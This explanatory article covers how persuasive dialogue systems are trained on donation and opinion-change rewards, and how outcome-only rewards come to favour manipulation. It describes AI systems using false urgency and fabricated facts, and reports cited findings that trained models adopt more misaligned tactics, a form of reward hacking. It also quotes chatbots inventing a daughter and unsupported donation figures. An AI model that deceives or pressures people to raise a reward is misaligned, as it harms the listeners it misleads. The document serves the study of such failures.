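# Training Persuasive Dialogue Systems on Donations, Opinion Change and Sales, and the Manipulative Tactics That Result

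## Persuasion, manipulation and outcome rewards

A persuasive dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation to change what someone thinks or does. Today it is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Researchers have built such systems to ask for charitable gifts, argue about politics, promote vaccination and sell goods. Some are ordinary chatbots instructed to persuade. Others are trained further, with the developer scoring each conversation by its result and adjusting the model to make high-scoring conversations more common.

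In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behavior in a specified direction. They measure it by what people think, choose or do afterwards. Neither that definition nor a score based on results depends on how the change comes about.

### Two replies, one donation

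Suppose a charity that funds school meals runs a chat system. The developers have given it a short fact sheet: a dollar buys four meals, and the charity publishes its accounts every spring. A woman has just earned two dollars for filling in a survey, and the system asks her to donate some of it. (PersuasionForGood, a dataset of human conversations, has roughly this setting.) She says she might, but that she never knows where the money goes.

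One possible reply is "A dollar pays for four school meals, and the accounts come out every spring if you want to check." Another is "A sponsor is doubling every gift, but only for the next ten minutes, so please decide now." The fact sheet mentions no sponsor or deadline. Suppose she gives a dollar either way.

### How a system learns from results

A language model's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each reply the model could give, based on the conversation so far. Before training, the policy might give the honest reply a probability of 20% and the false deadline 1%. Training changes the model's numerical weights, which changes these probabilities.

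An *outcome reward* is a score based on the result of a conversation, not on how the persuader (the system or person doing the persuading) reached it. A donation reward is the amount given, or whether the listener agreed to give. A stance-change reward is the listener's stated opinion after the conversation minus their stated opinion before it.

*Reinforcement learning* raises the reward by trial and error. The policy holds many conversations, each conversation is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make replies from better-than-usual conversations more probable. The process then repeats with the updated policy. In a conversation of several turns, the score comes only at the end and applies to every reply, so a greeting that had no effect is reinforced as much as the sentence that persuaded the person to donate. It takes many conversations for the replies that made a difference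 to be reinforced more than the others.

Training a model on persuasion outcomes takes far more conversations than most researchers could hold with real people, so a second language model commonly plays the listener. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a model to act as prosecutor in historical London criminal trials. The model sends three messages to a simulated juror, which reports a probability of conviction after each. Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same case and favors those that score above the group's average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used a simpler method. They collected conversations with simulated users, labeled them thumbs up or thumbs down, trained the model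 on the labels, and repeated the process. They expect either kind of algorithm to produce manipulation, because they think the feedback causes it.

When real results are slow or expensive to collect, a developer can train a *reward model* to predict the outcome reward of a reply or a whole conversation, then train the policy on its predictions. The best-known related method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes as learning a reward function from people's judgments and then training a system to maximize it. A reward model also introduces errors. For example, it may predict a large donation after a reply that would persuade nobody, and training will then make that reply more common.

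### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. Philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also notes that a definition that includes both trickery and pressure covers more cases but leaves open what they have in common. For someone deciding what a training reward should discourage, covering more cases is probably more important than explaining what they share.

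El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in the output of language models. They use "persuasion" to cover both, meaning influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the listener's autonomy or the quality of her decision. Deception is only one form of manipulation, since a system can play on someone's emotions without making her believe anything false.

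They also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. An honest argument for a healthier diet can end in an eating disorder, which is a bad outcome from a fair process. The false deadline is roughly the reverse. The dollar still buys four meals and the woman can spare it, but she decided in a hurry and on false information.

Nothing in their definition of manipulative output requires an intention or a hidden aim. Carroll and colleagues give more weight to where the influence comes from. They describe manipulation along four axes:

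- *Incentive:* the behavior increases the reward that the system receives during training.
- *Intent:* one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves some objective.
- *Covertness:* the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm:* the influence leaves the person worse off.

They do not give a final definition of manipulation. They consider an incentive neither necessary nor sufficient, and they see difficulties both in including intent and in leaving it out. They think covertness is likely a prerequisite, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not.

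*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that is hidden from the user. Read literally, this definition does not cover the school-meals system's false deadline, because the system has openly asked for a donation. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition clearly does. The 2026 definition does cover a shopping assistant that covertly steers buyers toward a sponsor's laptop, even if every sentence the assistant produces is true. Whether El-Sayed and colleagues' definition also covers the shopping assistant depends on what the assistant left out.

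Intent is harder to judge, because it is unclear what would count as intent in a trained policy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that manipulation can result from a badly specified objective that no developer meant to be manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) sets out the philosopher Michael Klenk's "indifference" criterion, on which influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons. This nearly describes *outcome-only training*, in which the outcome reward is the only substantive term in the score. Awkwardly, the criterion might also count the honest reply as manipulation, because training would have kept that reply for the money it brought in, whether or not four meals for a dollar is a good reason to give.

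El-Sayed and colleagues' approach is more usable for reading transcripts. A transcript contains the words and often the facts the persuader had, whereas Carroll and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how to measure intent.

### Guilt, flattery and selective facts

Even with a definition, people classify particular persuasive tactics differently. Wei and colleagues use a list of 42 tactics adapted from earlier research. They class 31 as "aligned", meaning acceptable, and 11 as misaligned. Their classification differs from El-Sayed and colleagues' on tactics that are important in fundraising.

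| Tactic | El-Sayed and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Manipulative strategy, higher risk of harm | Aligned |
| Praise or flattery | Means of building rapport, intermediate risk | Aligned |
| True but selective facts | Alteration of the choice environment, intermediate risk | No separate entry; framing is aligned |
| Threat | Manipulative strategy, higher risk of harm | Misaligned |

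Accounts that require manipulation to be covert have trouble explaining guilt trips, because the target usually knows what is going on. Trickery accounts explain them better, as attempts to induce inappropriate or excessive guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation, but keeping one's survey money is hardly such a plan. On the trickery view, it is fair to tell the woman that "some children here go without lunch", but unfair to tell her that "a child will go hungry tonight because of you".

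Flattery is a problem for the trickery accounts because it doesn't have to give anyone a false belief or an unfitting emotion. El-Sayed and colleagues define flattery as insincere praise and class it as a way of building trust, which can serve honest argument and manipulation equally well. A program that tells someone "You sound like a generous person" after reading two sentences from them is using a mild form of flattery. Whether this is manipulation probably depends on how much it influences the person's decision.

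True statements can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. But every message leaves facts out, and even the honest reply about school meals omitted most of what one could know about the charity. A sensible test is whether the omitted facts would have changed the listener's mind, but applying it requires a judge who has those facts.

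El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. Any count of manipulative tactics therefore depends on which tactics the researchers classify as manipulative. Wei and colleagues don't count guilt or flattery, so their counts are probably too low by El-Sayed and colleagues' standard.

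### Distortive and coercive tactics

The 11 misaligned tactics fall into two classes. *Distortive* tactics give a false picture of the facts. Wei and colleagues list false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumors presented as evidence. *Coercive* tactics work by pressure, threat, false authority or dependence. The ones they list include threats, group pressure, impersonating an official, misstating the rules of the decision, and "belief coercion", which means dictating the conclusion the listener should reach.

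Wei and colleagues use "coercive" for some behavior that is milder than the word suggests, so a rise in coercive tactics need not mean a rise in threats. Their examples of coercive language include "I urge you to update your belief", which most philosophers would call pressure at most. Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, reserve coercion for cases where someone reduces a person's acceptable choices to one.

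The distortive class includes two distinct errors. *Fabrication* is making a factual claim with no basis in the information the persuader was given, such as saying that a sponsor doubles every gift. *Misrepresentation* is distorting information the persuader did have. If a dollar buys four meals according to the fact sheet, "a dollar feeds a child for a month" is misrepresentation. Both labels apply whether or not the system knew the claim was false, but applying them requires a fixed body of information to check against, which is why Wei and colleagues chose trials with a written list of evidence for each case.

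*False urgency* is an invented deadline or shortage. An honest persuader may mention a real deadline, because it is a reason to decide soon. Wei and colleagues accordingly class time pressure as aligned and false information as distortive, so an auditor using their list would mark the ten-minute offer as both time pressure and false information. The fabrication makes the offer manipulative, and the time limit gives the woman little chance to discover it.

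### Why the reward does not depend on the means

Wei and colleagues write the problem down compactly. Let τ be the sequence of messages the persuader sends over T turns, and let μ(t) be the listener's belief in the desired conclusion after turn t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The persuasive effect of the conversation is

J(τ) = μ(T) − μ(0).

Under this formula, a conversation's score depends only on how much the listener's belief changes. If two conversations each move the listener from 0.3 to 0.8, both score 0.5, whatever the persuader said. Similarly, a donation reward depends only on the amount given.

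The equality carries over into training. Suppose GRPO compares four attempts at the school-meals conversation. The honest reply and the one with the false deadline each earn a dollar, and two clumsy attempts earn nothing. The average is 50 cents, so both successful attempts are 50 cents above it, and training reinforces them equally.

Across many listeners, the two replies rarely earn the same average reward. If the honest reply wins a dollar from 50 people in 100 and the false deadline wins one from 60, their average rewards are 50 and 60 cents, and training favors the false deadline. The formula doesn't reward dishonesty itself. If listeners checked claims and refused to give to liars, the same formula would favor the honest reply. But a lie lowers the reward only if the listener notices it before the conversation ends.

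In practice, the training score usually has a few more terms. Wei and colleagues add a small bonus for correct format and a light penalty for drifting from the starting model. Neither term measures whether a claim is true, and the penalty preserves honesty only to the extent that the starting model was honest. They define aligned persuasion as maximizing J(τ) while keeping L(τ), a separate score for the acceptability of the tactics, at or above a chosen minimum, a condition that outcome-only training omits.

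Researchers call the result *reward hacking*, meaning that a system raises its measured score at the expense of what the score was supposed to represent. In the usual examples the measurement is flawed, as when a reward model overrates confident nonsense. Here the measurement can be accurate, since the woman did give a dollar, and the problem is the objective. Wei and colleagues call it underspecified because it rewards a change of belief without specifying how the change should come about. A developer who wanted only the dollar would have no grounds to call the deadline a hack.

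Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence people whenever it can affect its reward by changing them. They suggest that designers remove or hide such incentives, for example by penalizing influence heavily. This remedy is available for other systems but not for persuasive ones, because a persuader with no incentive to influence its listener would be useless. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a tutoring program that is meant to change what students believe. The developer of a persuasive system therefore has to keep the incentive and restrict the means the system uses to influence people.

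Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because of limited data, too little training or low capacity. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors did act on theirs, using more misaligned tactics after training than before.

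## What a donation or a changed opinion measures

Researchers who train persuasive systems use "success" to mean several different results. Much of the work on donations relies on the PersuasionForGood conversations, so what a donation measures depends largely on the design of the experiment that produced them.

### The PersuasionForGood experiment

For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) recruited pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly chose one worker in each pair to be the persuader, who had to convince the other, the listener, to donate part of the listener's pay for the task to Save the Children, an international children's charity. Persuaders received tips on tactics, with sample sentences. Listeners knew only that they would be talking about a charity.

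Each person had to complete at least ten turns. Afterwards, both privately typed how much they wanted to give, up to their full payment, which was small. The researchers deducted each amount from that person's pay and gave it to the charity.

Before the conversation, participants answered 62 questions from four psychological questionnaires. These covered the "Big Five" personality traits, moral concerns such as care and fairness, personal values, and whether the person tends to decide by reasoning or intuition. Afterwards, participants completed a second survey on their age, income and other background.

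The dataset contains 1,017 conversations from 1,285 participants. The average donation was $0.35. Of the listeners, 545 (54%) donated, as did 424 (42%) of the persuaders.

### Which tactics went with giving

In 300 of the conversations, four research assistants labeled which of ten tactics the persuaders' sentences used. Wang and colleagues then used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no result, to test which tactics were associated with a donation. A positive number in the table means the tactic was associated with a higher chance of donating.

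| Tactic | What the persuader does | Association with giving |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence | 0.06 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells stories, or arouses empathy, anger or guilt | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials and record | −0.11 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a small gift first, then a larger one | 0.06 |
| Self-modeling | Announces their own intention to give | −0.02 |
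| Personal story | Describes a donor's or beneficiary's experience | 0.36 |
| Donation information | Explains how to give and how much | 0.31 (significant) |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the listener knows the charity | 0.11 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the listener's views on the charity or task | −0.004 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the listener's relevant experiences | 0.02 |

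Only donation information reached statistical significance, in a sample of 252 listeners. Wang and colleagues suggest that clear instructions may make giving easier. They also suggest that causation may run the other way, because people who already want to give may ask how to do it, which leads the persuader to explain.

The result could also be due to chance. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) points out that the analysis did not correct for testing ten tactics at once. If none of the ten had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would look significant about 40% of the time.

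Petrova and colleagues had three language models label all 10,600 persuader turns in the dataset, this time with 41 tactics, which separated guilt from the other emotional appeals. According to the main labeling model, 33% of listeners donated in conversations that contained a guilt appeal, compared with 56% in the rest. The donation rate was 46% when guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 34% when it first appeared in the middle, and 16% when it first appeared late. Only the late figure differed significantly from the 56%. Persuaders may well have turned to guilt because the listener was already refusing, so the lower donation rate is not good evidence that guilt backfires.

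The same problem affects the tactic that did best, reciprocity, in which the persuader offers to do something in return. Listeners donated in 72% of the conversations with it and 52% of those without. But in the example Petrova and colleagues quote, the listener had apparently already agreed to donate, because the persuader says "That's great! Every bit helps" before offering to match the donation.

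The random assignment in the original experiment does not solve this, because Wang and colleagues randomized who was the persuader, not which tactics the persuader used. A persuader who hears "I don't have much money" will choose the next sentence accordingly. Listeners who were more agreeable or had a stronger moral concern for care gave more often, and they probably also drew different replies from their persuaders. To learn what effect a tactic has, a researcher would have to assign it at random.

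The conversations are even less informative about the worst tactics. Petrova and colleagues found threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity in only 0.2% of turns, so the dataset provides hardly any evidence on whether a false ten-minute deadline raises more money than an honest reply.

### Saying yes, naming an amount and paying

A listener asked to donate may agree, name an amount, and later pay. Researchers have used each of these as the measure of success, but the three measures give different results more often than one might expect.

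In the 300 labeled conversations, 236 listeners agreed to donate. When they reached the private text box, 88 of them (37%) gave nothing, 22 (9%) gave less than they had said, and seven gave more. Wang and colleagues report the first two shares as 43% and 11%, which would fit a total of about 205 people rather than 236.

This is probably because saying yes is free and ends an awkward exchange, while the text box is private. If so, a reward for agreement would favor tactics that make refusal embarrassing. For example, the school-meals system might ask, "You wouldn't let these children go hungry, would you?" Many people would say they wouldn't but still keep their two dollars.

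A developer can make this problem worse when preparing the data. One model published on Hugging Face predicts from the listener's messages whether she will donate. Its developer excluded 146 conversations in which the listener seemed to pledge an amount but then gave nothing. The count is rough, because the developer searched for any nonzero sum of money, which would also catch "I gave $20 to my church last year". But a reward model trained without broken pledges has little chance to learn that people break them, so it will probably overrate replies that win pledges that listeners won't keep.

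Some people also refuse during the conversation but donate afterwards. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, count this as a change of mind, along with agreeing and then not donating. Their training reward has separate terms for agreement and donation amount, and a third that penalises changes of mind.

Even the recorded donation amounts are not fully reliable. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda put each participant's payment at $2 and, since nobody could give more than their payment, cut any larger recorded amount to $2. Petrova and colleagues, working from the same conversations, report an average gift of $2.17, or $4.05 among those who gave. An average of $4.05 is impossible if nobody had more than $2 to give, so some recorded amounts are presumably sums that people typed but could not have paid. A reward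 based on the uncorrected amounts would depend heavily on a few such entries. The share of participants who gave is much more reliable, since Petrova and colleagues find the same 545 donors as the original analysis.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, preferred the share of donors to the amount donated for a related reason. They replaced the human persuader with a chatbot, paid 790 people $2 each, and argued that the $2 limit left the amounts too little room to vary. The chatbot asked anyone who agreed to donate whether they would consider giving more, so the amount named in the conversation partly reflected that request. Participants again entered their final donation privately, and it could differ from what they had promised. Forty-five percent donated, compared with 54% in the study with human persuaders, but the two studies used separate samples, so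 the difference is not a reliable estimate of how much worse the chatbot was.

Other researchers count something earlier or more hypothetical than a gift:

- *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) analyzes which tactics raise the listener's intention to donate by at least one level on a scale. A listener can move up from outright refusal and still be reacting negatively.
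- Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, call a PersuasionForGood conversation persuasive if the listener donated. For a second dataset, in which language models play both sides and there is no money, they let GPT-4 judge the outcome from the text. They checked 50 of those conversations by hand and found high agreement.
- Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, show a real conversation that ended in a gift of $0.05 beside an altered version with a donation of $1.00. The five cents came from a person. The dollar belongs to a conversation that never took place.

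A claim that one system "raises donations" more than another therefore means little until one knows which of these results the researchers counted.

### Measuring a change of opinion

Changing an opinion usually involves no payment, so researchers rely on what the listener reports. The simplest method is to ask for the same rating before and after the conversation. For example, a person rates from 0 to 100 how much she agrees that her city should close its center to cars, and the researcher subtracts her first rating from her second.

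Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the persuader. People think the question over, use the scale a little differently the second time, or guess what the researcher hopes to see. Someone who gave an unusually extreme answer the first time tends to give a more moderate one the next, because the first was extreme partly by chance.

Researchers usually deal with this by using a control group. They randomly assign some listeners to a conversation about something else, or to no conversation, and ask everyone the same question twice. The persuader's estimated effect is the average change among listeners in the persuasive conversation minus the average change among controls. If the controls talked about gardening, this estimate includes the effect of any relevant facts the persuader supplied, but if they read those facts on a plain page, it includes only what the conversation added.

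The third method replaces the person with a language model that simulates a listener and outputs a probability, as Wei and colleagues did with their juror. The method is cheap, and the developer can reset the simulated listener to exactly the same starting point as often as necessary, which is impossible with a person. But it measures only a change in the model's output, so a separate test has to establish whether people's opinions would change by the same amount, or at all.

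None of these methods shows that the listener will act differently. Experiments with people have found that effects on attitudes do not correlate with effects on behavior, and changes of opinion can fade.

### Changes the persuader did not cause

Suppose a listener rates the car ban at 40 before a conversation and 52 afterwards. Listeners in the control group also start at 40 on average, and they end at 43 without hearing any argument for the ban. The estimated effect is

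(52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 9 points.

A stance-change reward computed from the single conversation is 12, but 3 of that is for movement that would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 9 is an estimate, because nobody can observe what this listener would have said without the conversation, and the control group gives only an average change.

Donations have the same flaw, often on a larger scale. Imagine that 100 people talk to the school-meals system and 54 give a dollar, while 40 out of 100 similar people give a dollar when they see only a donation button. The system caused about 14 gifts, but a donation reward adds up to $54. The reward also doesn't measure harm. If the system's pushiness puts off a woman who would have given, the reward is zero, the same as for someone who was never going to give.

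PersuasionForGood has no control group of this kind, since every listener faced a persuader. The closest substitute is the persuaders themselves, 42% of whom gave although nobody was assigned to persuade them. The roles were random, but the 12-point gap between persuaders and listeners is not exactly the effect of being persuaded, because the persuaders had just spent ten turns arguing for the charity, and some had promised to give as part of their pitch. Still, their gifts suggest that a fair number of the listeners would have given without much persuasion.

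How much this distorts training depends on which conversations the algorithm compares. GRPO compares attempts at the same case, so if every attempt includes the same 3 points of unrelated movement, subtracting the group's average removes them. Real people each have only one conversation, so the unrelated gifts remain in the scores. But as long as the system tries its replies at random, people who would give anyway appear about equally often after the honest reply and after the false deadline, so they slow learning without favoring either reply.

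The bias is more serious when a system learns from recorded human conversations, because the persuaders chose their tactics after seeing how the listener reacted. If a persuader offers to match a gift that the listener has already promised, the offer will look like the cause of the gift.

Rewarding a system for donations that people would have made anyway is also a serious problem when the system can choose whom to approach. Suppose one person will give a dollar regardless, while another has a 30% chance of giving a dollar if the system talks to her and will otherwise give nothing. Talking to the first person earns a reward of 100 cents but raises no additional money, while talking to the second earns 30 cents on average, all of it additional. A system trained on the donation reward will learn to approach the first person.

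Fundraising researchers have instead tried to select people by the expected change in their giving. Drouvelis and Marx (2022) tested whether a short survey about people's beliefs, including what they thought others gave, could identify who would give more if they received certain information. They then randomly assigned the information in later requests so they could compare the gifts of similar people with and without it.

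## Training a system to raise donations

None of the four systems below was trained in the obvious way, by talking to people and being rewarded for what they donated. The earliest had no donation term in its reward, two later ones relied on ChatGPT's judgment of whether a listener would give, and the most recent used small reward models that predict giving. Only the paper on the earliest system reports money that people gave.

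### Rewarding replies for avoiding mistakes

Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, were mainly trying to fix two faults of the chatbots of their time, which repeated themselves and contradicted what they had said earlier. They started from a model that had learned to imitate the PersuasionForGood conversations. They did without a simulated listener, because they thought a good one would be as hard to build as the persuader. Instead, training went through recorded human conversations one turn at a time:

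1. The model read the conversation so far and wrote ten candidate replies.
2. Automatic detectors labeled each candidate. A reply was repetitive if at least half of the distinct words in it and an earlier sentence, taken together, appeared in both. It was inconsistent if it contradicted a short profile of the speakers, for example by thanking a listener for a donation she had refused to make.
3. Each reply received a fixed score. The human persuader's own reply earned 10, an acceptable candidate that used a recognized tactic earned 3, an acceptable one without a tactic earned 2, and a repetitive or inconsistent one earned −2. Very long sentences lost 3 points.
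4. The algorithm made high-scoring replies more probable, and the conversation continued with the human's reply.

Nothing in this score depends on the donation. The human persuader's reply earned 10 even if the listener went on to give nothing.

Shi and colleagues added persuasion in a separate step. One expert held ten conversations with the model and marked every acceptable reply among the ten candidates at each turn, which took three hours. A classifier trained on those choices then helped select the system's replies. The researchers had first tried to use this classifier as a reward, but it favored common sentences and the model soon produced them all the time, a small but clear case of reward hacking. They then gave up the idea.

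They then tested four versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people each. As in the original experiment, people typed their donation privately after the conversation.

| Version | Average gift | Share who gave | Persuasiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $0.33 | 50% | 2.33 |
| With a filter for repetition and inconsistency | $0.38 | 57% | 2.73 |
| With the filter and the expert's choices | $0.62 | 72% | 2.72 |
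| With the filter, the expert's choices and reinforcement learning | $0.53 | 61% | 2.98 |

The version without reinforcement learning raised the most money. With about 50 people per version, the 11-point gap in the share of people who donated has a margin of error of roughly 18 points, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning reduced giving, let alone increased it. People also rated the fully trained system as more persuasive than the version that raised more money, which is a reason to be careful with persuasiveness ratings.

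Shi and colleagues' survey covered repetition, consistency, fluency, persuasiveness and the overall experience, but they did not measure manipulation. The sample conversations suggest they would have found some. The fully trained system told one user "I have a daughter myself" and claimed to know what it is like to go to bed hungry. Shi and colleagues highlight this as an example of a personal story, one of the recognized tactics, so such a reply would have earned 3 points in training instead of 2. Another version, trained without reinforcement learning or the expert's choices, claimed to have given $1 when a user asked whether it had donated, and the user decided to give $1 too.

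Training could produce both fabrications without rewarding donations. Some human persuaders have daughters and give to charity, and a model that copies their sentences will make the same claims falsely.

### Searching for the tactic most likely to win a yes

A system can also seek donations without further training by simulating how the conversation might continue before it replies. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) did this with ChatGPT in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*. Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method known for its success in the board game Go, simulates possible moves and runs more simulations of those that have turned out well.

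Here a move is one of seven options: a greeting, a logical appeal, an emotional appeal, an appeal to the charity's credibility, a question about the charity, a request for a donation, or a reply with no particular tactic. Yu and colleagues left out personal stories and announcements of the persuader's own gift because they considered these unsuitable for a chatbot, and this would at least discourage the system from inventing personal details such as a daughter.

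Before each reply, the program chooses a tactic to explore by computing a score for each one:

score = Q + c × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this tactic)

Q is the average result of the tactic so far, and c sets how much the program favors tactics it has rarely tried. ChatGPT then writes a reply using the chosen tactic, and answers that reply in the role of the listener.

To judge the result, the program adds a direct question about donating and has ChatGPT answer it several times as the listener. A refusal counts as −1, a negative reaction as −0.5, a neutral one as 0, a positive one as 0.5 and an agreement to donate as 1. In one example from the paper, five answers are neutral, two are positive and one is an agreement, so the value is

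(5 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1) / 8 = 0.25.

The program uses this value to update Q for every tactic that led to that point, then starts again. After ten rounds, which took about 35 seconds in the tests with people, it chooses the tactic it has tried most often. From the replies it has already generated for that tactic, it sends the one with the highest estimated value. The program therefore measures success by a simulated listener's willingness to say yes, and its calculation doesn't include any payments.

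Yu and colleagues compared the planner with ChatGPT choosing its own tactics and with a system that followed expert rules, with 35 to 40 survey responses for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the donation probability was 0.79 for the planner, 0.73 for ChatGPT and 0.72 for the rule-based system. These are survey ratings, so they are comparable to stated intentions, not to the private donations in the previous experiment.

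This is the only one of the four systems whose developers measured manipulation. They asked people to rate how manipulative the chatbot was from 1 to 5. The planner scored lowest at 2.29, compared with 2.64 for the rules and 2.96 for ChatGPT. The planner asked for money less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often later, which may have made it seem less pushy.

The ratings are encouraging about pressure, because people can tell when they are being pressured. They are much weaker evidence about fabrication, because a listener who believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it. In one conversation, the planner's chatbot claimed that $50 provides ten families with clean water for a month and that $5 buys malaria medication for a child. The background information in its prompt contained neither figure and said only that gifts of a dollar or two go a long way. ChatGPT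 therefore made the figures up, even if they happen to be correct. The user strongly agreed that the chatbot had increased their intention to donate.

### Learning tactics from transcripts

Yu and colleagues wrote their list of tactics by hand. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a program to discover tactics in recorded conversations. The method has three stages.

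In the first stage, an encoder compresses each of the persuader's replies into a weighted mixture of a small number of vectors (lists of numbers). A language model then reconstructs the reply from this mixture and the earlier conversation. If the reconstruction succeeds, the mixture has presumably captured what the reply was doing, and it serves as the tactic. In the second stage, a planner learns to predict the mixture from the earlier conversation alone, because the reply won't exist yet when the system is used. The third stage applies reinforcement learning to the same recorded conversations, giving more weight to choices that led to better results than expected.

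After each turn, ChatGPT judges ten times whether the listener has refused (−1), is neutral (−0.5), is positive but undecided (0.1) or has decided to donate (1). The reward is the average of the ten scores. In testing, a conversation succeeds if this average exceeds 0.6 within ten turns. For example, six judgments of "decided to donate" and four of "positive" average 0.64, which is a success, but if the other four are "neutral", the average is 0.4 and the conversation has not yet succeeded.

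An earlier planner used a threshold of 0.1, so one "decided to donate" vote and nine "positive" votes would have counted as agreement. He et al. were right to raise the threshold, but the stricter test still measures only whether listeners agree to donate, and many PersuasionForGood listeners broke their promises.

"Simulation-free" in the title means that the system is trained without a live simulated listener. The work still relies heavily on simulation, since ChatGPT wrote the later turns of 5,579 training conversations, and in the main test one language model tries to persuade another.

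The persuader in that test was a small model with 1.8 billion adjustable weights. It succeeded in 79.5% of conversations with the planner and 63% without it, while ChatGPT without a planner succeeded in 46%. He and colleagues also ran the evaluation with a different version of ChatGPT as the judge. The small model then succeeded in 80% of conversations with the planner and 73% without it, and ChatGPT succeeded in 53%. The planner's advantage for the small model therefore shrank from 16.5 percentage points to 7. Because the effect depends so much on the version of the judge, it is hard to estimate how much more money the planner would raise.

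He et al. did not measure manipulation, and their design makes it harder to look for. It represents tactics as mixtures of vectors, without names like "emotional appeal" that would let an auditor ask what each tactic permits. The paper gives sample sentences for the four most common tactics, which are greetings, questions about whether the listener knows the charity, descriptions of its work, and thanks. These seem harmless, but readers can infer little from them about the rarer tactics. The paper lists making the tactics easier to explain as future work.

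### Adding personality and a penalty for changing one's mind

The system that Zeng and colleagues published in January 2026 comes closest to training on a donation reward. It chooses among 27 tactics, including appeals to the charity's credibility, praise for the listener and questions about the donation amount. The model Mistral 7B plays the listener in each conversation.

At every turn, a classifier labels what the listener just did, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity. If the listener asked a direct question, the system answers from a template or a database. Otherwise, a trained policy chooses the tactic based on a numerical summary of the conversation and an estimate of the listener's personality.

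The personality estimate uses 81 numbers to represent 32 relevant attributes from PersuasionForGood's participant surveys. Twenty-five attributes are already numerical, and the system converts each of the other seven into eight numbers (25 + 7 × 8 = 81). A small network predicts all 81 numbers from the latest exchange and updates them as the conversation continues. Its predictions correlate with people's survey answers but leave much of the variation unexplained, which is unsurprising because the network infers them from a sentence or two.

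The policy learns by estimating, for each tactic, the total reward still to come if it uses that tactic now. After each turn, training moves the estimate toward

reward for this turn + 0.99 × estimated value of the best next tactic.

This lets a tactic get credit for a donation that comes several turns later. One copy of the network chooses the best next tactic and a second copy estimates its value, because a single network doing both tends to overestimate the value of the tactics it chooses.

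### What the reward formula favors

The paper's formula for the reward at each turn uses the symbol for change of mind twice, once where the text clearly means agreement. Read literally, it would reward changes of mind. With the slip corrected, it is

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind.

Suppose each signal runs from 0 to 1. The maximum donation of $2 counts as 1, and so does a change of mind in either direction.

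| What the listener does | Agreement | Donation | Change of mind | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and gives $2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agrees and gives $1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agrees, then gives nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Refuses and gives nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses, then gives $1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses, then gives $0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.1 |

A broken promise scores 0.2 and an honest refusal scores 0, although the charity receives the same amount from both. The penalty would have to be at least 0.4 to remove this advantage. Someone who first refuses, then reconsiders and gives 50 cents, gets the lowest score in the table.

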